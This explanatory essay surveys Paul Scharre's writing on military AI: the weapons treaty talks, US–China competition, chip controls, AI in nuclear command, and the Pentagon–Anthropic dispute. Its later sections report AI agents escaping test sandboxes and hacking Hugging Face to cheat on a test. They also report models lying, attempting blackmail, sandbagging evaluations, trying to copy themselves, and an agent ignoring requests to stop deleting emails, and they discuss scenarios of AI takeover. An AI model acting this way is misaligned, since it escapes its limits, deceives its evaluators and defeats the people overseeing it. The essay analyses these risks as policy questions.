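UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted countries to agree on binding rules by the end of 2026. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In March, the draft text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported, wording close to the Pentagon's own. According to the chair's account in a United Nations transcript, an expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement on September 4 but left open whether the agreement would be binding. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign coalition, had urged governments to defend the text and back negotiations on a binding protocol.

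Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed such negotiations at the November conference. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Governments instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left its legal status unsettled. They have until 2028 to do so, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement, while activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking anything stronger.

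The result fits Scharre's prediction that the major military powers would not accept a ban. Campaigners can answer that most countries favor a treaty and could write one outside the convention, as countries did for landmines in 1997. Such a treaty might shame the holdouts over time, but it would not bind Russia, whose drones Ukrainian investigators have been taking apart.

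## Four Battlegrounds and competition with China, from 2019

Any treaty has to restrain governments that fear falling behind, and from 2019 Scharre wrote a good deal about that fear. In *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), he argued that each country is in more danger from everyone believing there is an AI race than from losing one. A government that thinks its rival is about to deploy a powerful system has a reason to skip tests and deploy first, even if the rival is far from ready.

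His example is a program that breaks into enemy networks without detection. The first government to use it would gain a great deal, so it might cut testing short. That would have been risky because the AI of the time was brittle, meaning it tended to fail badly outside the conditions it was built for. Researchers had made a plastic turtle that an object-recognition program misidentified as a rifle, and a few small squares stuck on a stop sign caused another program to classify it as a speed limit sign. Scharre wanted more money for safety research, teams of mock attackers to test systems before use, and less talk of an arms race from officials. Pascal and Hwang (2019) made a similar case later that year in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, calling for a mix of competition and cooperation with China.

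### Why Scharre says it is not an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) challenged the phrase "AI arms race" using the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which two rivals are in an arms race when competition between them makes their military spending grow abnormally fast. Military spending normally grows about 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race the rate exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25.

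Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defense budget for fiscal year 2020. That was roughly 0.7 percent of the total, which Scharre later rounded to "about 1%" when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. He added that the Pentagon's real top priority, judging by its spending, was the F-35 fighter. He compares AI to electricity rather than to a weapon, and most private investment in it has nothing to do with arms.

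The budget figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is six years old and Wallace's test is about how fast spending grows. Even a tiny program can grow by 25 percent a year. But Scharre's argument does not depend much on the label, because he thinks the competition is dangerous anyway. He calls it a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Possible results include the competition in speed that he had described in *Army of None* and a "race to the bottom" on safety.

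Militaries have cut corners before on programs that didn't involve AI. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the program had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Slow bureaucracy doesn't prevent this either. The F-35 took 25 years to go from concept to first deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight.

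Scharre's main remedy was better testing, and he wanted the US government to explain publicly why rivals would benefit from testing too. Open Philanthropy and the Carnegie Corporation helped pay for the article. He admitted to TIME that worry about accidents is a minority view among national security officials, who tend to put staying ahead of competitors first.

### What the two countries are competing over

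*Four Battlegrounds* (2023) starts from a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, when countries rose or fell according to how quickly they industrialized, and coal, steel and later oil became measures of national power. Scharre argues that the equivalents in an age of AI are data, computing power, talent and institutions. He discussed all four with 80,000 Hours after the Trump administration had begun moving to sell advanced chips to China.

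Scharre leaves algorithms, the methods by which AI systems learn, off the list, although every AI system needs them. He reasons that they are hard to keep secret and spread quickly, so no country can hold an advantage in them for long. He allows that this could change if AI companies started guarding their methods the way drug companies do.

Scharre thinks the United States and China are about even on data, though people in Washington often give China the edge because it has more people and fewer limits on spying on them. American companies can draw on users around the world, and Facebook and YouTube each have more than two billion. The Chinese government does not simply hand its surveillance data to Chinese companies, and it has passed privacy rules that limit what they can collect themselves. Facial recognition is an exception, because Chinese companies in that field do benefit from the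 state's cameras.

Scharre sees a "massive" American lead in compute. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC, which makes them in Taiwan, relies on American equipment and software. This gives Washington power over chips that never enter the United States. If a Chinese company designs a chip above a certain performance level and has TSMC make it, US export controls forbid shipping it back to China. The lead is vulnerable because the most important factories in the world for AI are about 100 miles from China, which has pledged to take Taiwan, by force if necessary.

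China trains more of the top AI researchers than any other country, but Scharre says most of them leave and many settle in the United States. He considers this a huge American strength that US immigration policy is wasting. That strength may also be shrinking. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked papers at a leading AI conference, found that the share of top-tier researchers working in China rose from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2022.

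Scharre sees no clear leader in institutions, by which he means the ability of armies, companies and governments to use AI well. China can move faster, but officials there tend to give the leadership whatever answer it wants. He cites China's Zero COVID policy, which contained the virus early on but later did great harm.

The book gives an example of the kind of failure that good institutions have to catch. Engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a robot to spot approaching people, using a squad of Marines. Then the Marines tried to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them because it had only learned what a walking person looks like.

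### Surveillance in China

Scharre sees the competition as broader than military power. He also worries about what kind of society AI will support, and his main warning is China's treatment of its own citizens. He told 80,000 Hours that police in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghur minority, scan people's faces and bodies at checkpoints and track cars by their license plates, and that even knives there carry QR codes. Elsewhere in China, officials may take an interest in a person who books a hotel room in their own city, or in two people who keep turning up at the same internet cafe.

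Scharre estimated that he could see about 200 cameras in Tiananmen Square. He concluded that their main purpose was to deter protests by letting people know the Party was watching, rather than to identify protest leaders.

China also sells these tools. *Killer Apps* describes a 2018 deal in which the Chinese company CloudWalk agreed to build a national face database for Zimbabwe and could send data on millions of faces back to China, which would help the company recognize people with dark skin. It is harder to say how much of the repression depends on AI. Many of the tools used in Xinjiang were low tech, according to the same essay, and police checkpoints don't require AI. The main argument for AI's importance is that it lets a government watch far more people than it could pay officers to follow.

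### "Losing the War of the Future"

By June 2026 Scharre was more pessimistic about the American position. *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) opens with the war against Iran, which lasted from February 28 to April 8. US forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes, but Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, destroyed or damaged at least eight US aircraft, and killed seven American service members. Scharre concludes that the United States has no discernible lead in drones or AI, the technologies now changing war, and will not be able to gain one.

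Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because it sets a whole country's output against one service's purchases, and Ukraine is fighting for survival along a front where it most needs small, short-range drones. The Pentagon has also announced plans for 340,000 cheap drones by 2027, but its record is poor. A 2023 program called Replicator was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems quickly and delivered hundreds.

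The prices of defending against drones look even worse:

| Interceptor | Cost | Cost relative to a $35,000 Iranian Shahed drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot missile | $4 million | About 114 times as much |
| Coyote | $125,000 | About 3.6 times as much |
| Merops | $15,000 | Less than half |

Scharre mentions recent estimates that a Shahed may cost only $7,000, which would make even the Merops twice as expensive as its target. These cost ratios leave out the value of what the drone would have hit. A Patriot that saves a $300 million radar plane is worth its price. The stronger argument is that the interceptors run out. Scharre says the United States used about half of its Patriots and 50 to 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles, and will need years to replace them.

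He finds "essentially technological parity" in AI, with Chinese models a few months behind American ones. One reason is adversarial distillation, in which a company sends a rival's model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers without permission. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported distillation by foreign competitors.

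The few-months figure may understate the American lead because it is based on released models. Anthropic, according to the essay, held back its Mythos model for fear of cyberattacks. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, warns that carefully chosen statistics can support almost any account of who is ahead, though its own review suggests that the United States is.

Scharre argues that if both sides have similar models, the winner will be whoever learns to use them better. Between the world wars, Britain was the first to innovate with aircraft carriers, but it gave responsibility for naval aviation to its air force and fell behind Japan and the United States. He also cites Stephen Biddle's study of land wars from 1956 to 1992, which found that the average gap between the two sides' military technology was less than three years. Since most wars are fought with roughly equal technology,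 something else has to explain who wins. The finding is a good reason to take adoption seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about what a large technological lead would do, because few wars in the sample involved one.

Scharre wants the Pentagon to measure its AI use, including its computing power and the number of people using the models, as carefully as it counts ships. He also criticizes military culture. The Navy turned a planned carrier-based combat drone into a refueling tanker, which he says protected pilots' jobs but limited the carrier's reach.

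### If models spread in months, why control chips?

Scharre also wants Washington to reinstate its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, and to work with Japan and the Netherlands on tighter limits for chip-making equipment. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print tiny circuits on silicon. China cannot buy these machines but has made progress with older deep ultraviolet ones. Scharre describes the older machines as unrestricted, although the Netherlands has required export licenses for some of them since 2023.

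Scharre acknowledges that chip controls do little against distillation, so he also proposes that Congress protect American AI companies from antitrust suits when they share information about it, and that the government sanction the Chinese companies responsible.

If Chinese companies can copy the abilities of American models within months, it isn't obvious what the United States gains by keeping chips from them. Scharre gives two answers.

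One of Scharre's answers is that having a model is different from being able to run it at scale. If two armies have the same model for analyzing drone video, but one can run 1,000 copies and the other only 100, the first can watch ten times as many feeds. He compares computing power across a whole economy to factory capacity in the industrial age. This argument differs from the usual case for controls, that they stop China from building the best models. It is the better of his answers because it holds even if every model leaks.

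However, a government short of chips can supply its military first. Controls would then hurt Chinese companies well before they hurt the Chinese army.

His other answer is to give the armed forces and cybersecurity experts more time to adapt, which they would have if controls on chips and distillation, together with companies' caution about releases, stretched a three-month lead to 18 months. But Scharre had told 80,000 Hours that the US military was, by a charitable estimate, five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, and perhaps ten, so a one-year lead "means nothing". Eighteen months is not much better unless the Pentagon speeds up a great deal. There are some signs that it has, since Scharre reports that more than a million of its people have now used the AI models on its networks.

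### Nvidia, Ding and the language of racing

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling chips to China keeps the country dependent on American technology. In April 2026 he said that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported. He has also warned that restrictions could give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected home market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

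Both men have commercial interests, since Nvidia wants the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that runs a working group on the controls, offers evidence against Huang's argument. It finds that selling China the H200, a powerful but not top-of-the-line Nvidia chip, helps Chinese companies make up for their shortage of compute and does not appear to slow China's push to replace American chips. If so, the sales do little to keep China dependent on those chips. The finding also suggests that controls will work only for a limited time, because China is trying to build its own chips whether or not Washington allows the sales.

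The political scientist Jeffrey Ding supports Scharre's emphasis on adoption and goes further. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that past industrial revolutions favored the countries that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economies over those that invented the most. That spread took decades and depended on a large supply of ordinary engineers who could apply the technology. This suggests that Scharre's talent battleground puts too much weight on star researchers. Ding has also argued that China is much better at inventing technology than at spreading it, which would make the American position stronger than Scharre's essay implies.

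Other critics object to describing AI competition as a race. A Lawfare article collects examples of American officials using the idea of a race to argue against caution. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment (AI that does not fully do what people intend). Some in Congress cite competition with China as a reason to regulate AI companies lightly.

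This is very close to what Scharre warned about in 2019 and 2021. In his 2026 essay, he puts "AI race" in quotation marks, but he also describes AI as a "constant race" and welcomes a Pentagon board that waives rules standing in the way of AI. He also says that speed alone is not enough and that the military needs guardrails and better testing. He has always wanted the United States to adopt military AI, so his earlier and later positions are compatible. But his emphasis has shifted a long way, and an official who wanted to skip a test could find more support in the later essay.

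### Chip policy in December 2026

The Biden administration began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licenses case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

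Scharre wrote that none of the chips had reached China by April. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the family that includes the H200. On November 17, it said it had stopped shipping them. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, reports that the company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Scharre has roughly the result he wanted for now, but it depends on a decision that Nvidia could reverse.

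The government has been closing loopholes in the controls. In May, the Commerce Department reminded exporters that they need a license to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other people's data centers abroad. On November 16, the department released a rule requiring licenses for chips in overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Data centers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name. The rule matters for Scharre's argument about scale because Chinese companies can run models just as well on rented chips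 as on their own.

Smuggling is the other gap. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, enough for several very large data centers. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believes smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that no company could stop smuggling alone and that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone diverting them. The committee wants Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the controls, to testify on December 17, and has authorized a subpoena in case he refuses.

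## General-purpose AI, nuclear weapons and catastrophic risk, from 2023

Scharre's later work deals with mistakes that could kill millions, whereas most of the accidents in *Army of None* kill a few people at a time. It begins with AI in nuclear command and control, which comprises the sensors, communications, people and procedures that governments use to detect a nuclear attack and to order or withhold a launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, a 2024 article in War on the Rocks, he and Michael Depp warned that AI could have "world-ending effects" if governments used it badly in nuclear command and control. They also argued that good uses of AI could lower the risk of nuclear war by improving early warning and making forces more likely to survive a first strike. The Pentagon had promised in 2022 to always keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, and Scharre and Depp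 wanted clearer guidance on what that meant.

### Always and never

Nuclear planners face an "always/never dilemma". Weapons must always launch when the president or another authorized person orders it, and must never launch otherwise. These demands conflict because every safeguard against an accidental or rogue launch could also block a real order. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that AI might help with both if engineers got it right. It might also give leaders more time to decide. They have only minutes to respond to an alarm, and they are under pressure to launch before incoming missiles destroy their own in the silos.

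His main example of what could go wrong is a false alarm in September 1983, when Soviet early-warning satellites mistook sunlight glinting off clouds for an American missile launch, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on watch in a bunker outside Moscow, knew that the satellites were new and didn't entirely trust them. He also thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He called the radar crews, who saw nothing, and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning, although he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

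Scharre says an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that a modern language model knows a lot about nuclear strategy and might also have found five missiles odd. Scharre agreed that it might, but asked how reliably. The same question applies to people, since Petrov was close to guessing and nobody knows how many other officers would have made the same decision.

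The Soviet Union also had a computer system, VRYAN, that was supposed to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack. It used signs such as the amount of blood in American blood banks and the locations of senior leaders. But the KGB rewarded its officers for sending reports, so they sent bogus ones, and the estimates were worthless.

### Nothing to train on

Honest reports would have solved only part of the problem, because AI systems learn from examples and there are no examples of a surprise nuclear attack. Engineers can test a self-driving car on the road and count its accidents, but they have no equivalent test for a system that predicts nuclear war. If the system estimates a 70 percent chance of attack, nobody can check the figure, and any explanation it produces may not match how it reached that estimate.

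This is made worse because attacks are rare. A warning system might detect every real attack and give a false alarm on only one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on any given day were one in 100,000, then over 100,000 days the system would give about 100 false alarms and one real one, so any given alarm would be about 99 percent likely to be false. In reality nobody knows the chance of an attack, so officers could not do this calculation.

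Scharre therefore judges each use separately:

| Use of AI | Scharre's view | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding mobile missile launchers in images | Accepts | People can check the answers |
| Arguing that an alarm is false | Might be valuable | It gives officers specific causes to check, and they still decide |
| Checking one algorithm with another, trained on different data | Worth considering for high-risk uses | The US already wants two independent kinds of sensor to confirm a launch |
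| Estimating the likelihood of an attack | Rejects | Nobody can train or test it properly |
| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Rejects | People understand the moral stakes |

Using AI to find evidence that an alarm is false partly avoids the data problem. There are no records of surprise nuclear attacks, but there are plenty of false alarms to learn from, including ones caused by research rockets and a training tape that someone loaded by mistake. The engineers would deliberately bias the system toward judging alarms false, so it might one day lead officers to dismiss a real attack. That would be terrible, but acting on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, and both the United States and Russia have built arsenals meant to survive a first strike and retaliate. The second algorithm is less reassuring because, while satellites and radars tend to fail for different reasons, two algorithms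 trained without data from a real attack could both be wrong.

### What human control means

AI could also make nuclear war more likely even if it has no role in the launch decision. Scharre doubts that better surveillance will let any country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, because the attacker would have to track nearly every submarine and mobile launcher in real time. But a government that fears such an attack may build more weapons or launch sooner in a crisis. He thinks China's nuclear buildup is partly a response to American drones and satellites. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also argues that governments' beliefs about technological progress can affect the risks they take with AI in nuclear forces.

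If Scharre could choose one binding international rule, it would require human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on that principle in November 2024. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites their agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus. Britain and France have made similar statements, and Scharre would like Russia to join them.

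Nobody has a good way to verify such a promise. Satellites can count missile silos, but no government will let a rival inspect its nuclear software. Scharre answers that the United States should keep people in control whatever others do, just as it gave up biological weapons even though other countries might have kept secret programs. This is a good reason for Washington to keep its promise, but neither side would know what the other has automated.

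In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp called the US-China agreement a "valuable first step" but described overall progress as modest. They wrote that the Pentagon was focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and giving nuclear uses lower priority. Work continued on some nuclear uses, including protecting nuclear communications from hackers.

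Others think that fears of AI starting a nuclear war are exaggerated. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that a US defense law also calls for a human in the loop, and argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues for weighing the benefits of AI as well as the costs. It describes recent writing on the subject as mostly negative, although its evidence is a chatbot search. An Irregular Warfare Center article argues nearly the opposite, that every trend in military AI runs against the lesson of Petrov.

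The promises and the law concern who makes the final decision. A president could make that decision personally and still depend on AI to sort the warning data and summarize what it means. If automation bias led the president to trust that summary too much, the decision would involve very little human judgment, even with a human in the loop. Scharre wants the military to decide which uses of AI are acceptable, in secret if necessary.

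### Biological weapons and adaptive malware

Only nine governments have nuclear weapons. Scharre is more worried about AI putting extreme violence within reach of many more people. He told 80,000 Hours that, given recent progress, it was "kind of bonkers" to doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, could transform society within a few decades. He added that even critics who put AGI ten years away are describing something very close, and that some things he had expected around 2040 had already happened.

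He finds drone swarms concerning, but said the "scary stuff" was combining AI with biological weapons and cyberattacks. AI could help people design more powerful biological weapons, and open-source models could make that help available to anyone. He thinks the most catastrophic outcomes are probably unlikely, but could not say how unlikely. His argument is that such a weapon could kill many people, possibly billions, which is a good reason for precautions even if the odds are low.

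In his cyberattack scenario, Scharre fears malware that could rewrite itself in response to the defenses it met. Malicious programs have copied themselves across networks since the 1980s, and some take over computers and use them for further attacks. Defenders against the Conficker worm had to fight one version after another, but people wrote each new version. In the interview, Scharre said that AI models had occasionally tried to copy themselves in tests but still lacked the necessary skill at software engineering, which he expected to improve.

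AI also helps defenders, who can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. As AI gets better at programming, new software may have fewer flaws. But Scharre suspects that attackers will take more risks than defenders. A criminal may not care exactly what an unpredictable AI program does once it is released, while a company has to worry that its defensive AI will identify employees as the weak point and lock them out.

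### Seizing power with fewer people

Scharre also considered whether AI could help a small group seize power. Dictators need soldiers who will obey them, and some have fallen when troops refused to fire on protesters. He suggested that some of the Eastern Bloc governments that collapsed in 1989 might have survived with enough autonomous weapons.

He was less convinced that one person, or an AI system itself, could take over a country, and wanted a more specific account of how that would work. He thought a takeover would probably require more automated armed forces and a society that depended more on computer networks. He was more concerned about a small group or an AI gaining control of large corporations, or of the information people rely on, which could bring political power without a conventional coup. He said he didn't know whether AI could make an authoritarian government permanent,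 but found the trends very worrying.

### When agents escaped

Scharre had found that security experts in Washington would study a long war between the United States and China, even one with limited nuclear strikes, in great detail. But if he described an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) escaping from a lab and shutting down a power grid, they told him he was watching too many movies. People had reacted the same way to drone swarms 15 years earlier. He could not fully explain this skepticism, but he thought some writers on AI had added to it by jumping from AGI to world conquest without explaining the steps in between.

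Part of his scenario came true in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), Scharre's colleagues Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan called it the first publicly known incident of its kind. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also disclosed that summer that agents had escaped during tests, according to Ben Hayum's CNAS report *Sovereign Agents*.

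Congress demanded testimony about these incidents, according to the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). In August the think tank CSIS advertised an event, *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026), with a member of Congress as the keynote speaker. Scharre had predicted that people would change their minds, and they did, much faster than they had about drone swarms.

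There is less agreement about what the escapes mean. An article in The National Interest (2026) argues that AI companies shouldn't talk as if escapes simply happen to them. People at OpenAI weakened the model's safety limits for the test, designed the environment, and gave the agents a tool that could reach the internet. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that commentators were lumping together incidents with different causes. In Meta's case, a testing error had given the model internet access. These are good arguments for better precautions, but human errors explain only how the models got the opportunity to attack another company, which nobody had asked them to do.

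Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. The incidents also weaken Scharre's view that skill was what AI still lacked, since the models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. But breaking into a company to cheat on a test is still far from spreading across the internet and adapting to every defense.

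Scharre's colleagues now emphasize loss of control more than he did in the interview. Scanlon and Egan warn that if capabilities keep outpacing control, the results could be far worse than a hacked company. The subtitle of Hayum's report refers to "Irreversible Loss of Control". Scharre reasonably asks for a specific account of how an AI could take over, but a takeover may not require automated armies. The agents in July acted through ordinary computer networks, which are already everywhere. By contrast, Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) raises the question of whether existential fears are overshadowing more immediate threats.

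### Language models in the Iran war

Scharre wrote in *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026) that the US military had already used AI tools in the war against Iran to combine intelligence, help rank targets and put together strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons for an attack. He expects militaries to adopt AI agents over the next few years for work ranging from maintenance to cyberattacks.

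This is earlier than he had forecast. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said it would take perhaps 15 to 20 years before AI analyzed and combined intelligence reports before commanders saw them, and before militaries used AI more widely to suggest courses of action. The military was doing at least a basic version of both in early 2026. Scharre still wrote that March that AI would probably take decades to transform warfare.

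Scharre expects slow change because armed forces adopt new technology slowly even when it works. Air Force drone pilots wear flight suits in cockpits on the ground, while the Army lets enlisted soldiers operate much the same aircraft and was quicker to automate takeoff and landing. But most of his examples are machines that people had to learn to use. An AI that can do much of a planner's or engineer's work could help armed forces adopt it. If AGI is as close as Scharre thinks it may be, his timetable for change in warfare looks too slow.

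### AI as an insider threat

In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre argues that militaries should treat AI "scheming" as a new kind of insider threat. An AI system schemes when it secretly pursues goals that its user or developer did not intend. In tests, models have lied, tried to blackmail users, deliberately underperformed on evaluations, and tried to secretly copy themselves. Militaries would therefore need to test AI systems before trusting them and keep monitoring them afterward.

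An AI system could also do harm without scheming. It might give intelligence analysts only information that supports what they already believe, or make things up. An enemy could corrupt its training data or plant false information for it to find. Scharre mentions a safety researcher at Meta whose AI agent began deleting her emails and ignored her requests to stop.

Safeguards can limit the damage even after a program gets out of control. The Stuxnet cyberweapon, which targeted Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers in 150 countries but caused little harm there because its designers had built in several safeguards. Russia's NotPetya worm had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage after spreading beyond Ukraine in 2017.

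The evidence for scheming is weaker than for these other failures because much of it comes from artificial tests. Scanlon and Egan report that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found cheating in at least one in six successful attempts at its hardest tasks. A model that cheats to finish a task does not necessarily have a hidden long-term goal, but either cheating or scheming would give a commander good reason to monitor it closely.

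### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who decides how the military may use a model. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term, and Anthropic refused.

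The first restriction conflicted directly with Pentagon policy, because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that to stay ahead of competitors it needed the best AI, without a company's restrictions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned of domestic surveillance and of weapons that would choose on their own whom to kill.

On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days. The war with Iran had started the day after Hegseth's deadline, and the military had reportedly used Anthropic's technology in the opening attacks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

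In his March 4 CNAS essay, Scharre did not say which side should give way. He praised the Pentagon's focus on speed but called it a fallacy that policies or ethical concerns were holding back military AI. He blamed bureaucracy, slow purchasing and a military culture that resists change. The long-unused senior review in Directive 3000.09 partly supports his view, since it can't have delayed many weapons, though it may have discouraged people from proposing some.

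Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that the judge considered the designation retaliation and did not see Anthropic's products as a meaningful threat to national security. On September 25, in a separate case under a different law, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quoted the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work.

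That fear resembles Scharre's worry about scheming, because in both cases a model might not do what the military expects. But removing one company's models protects the Pentagon only from that company. Any replacement could scheme too, so the Pentagon would need the same testing and monitoring.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. In November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.
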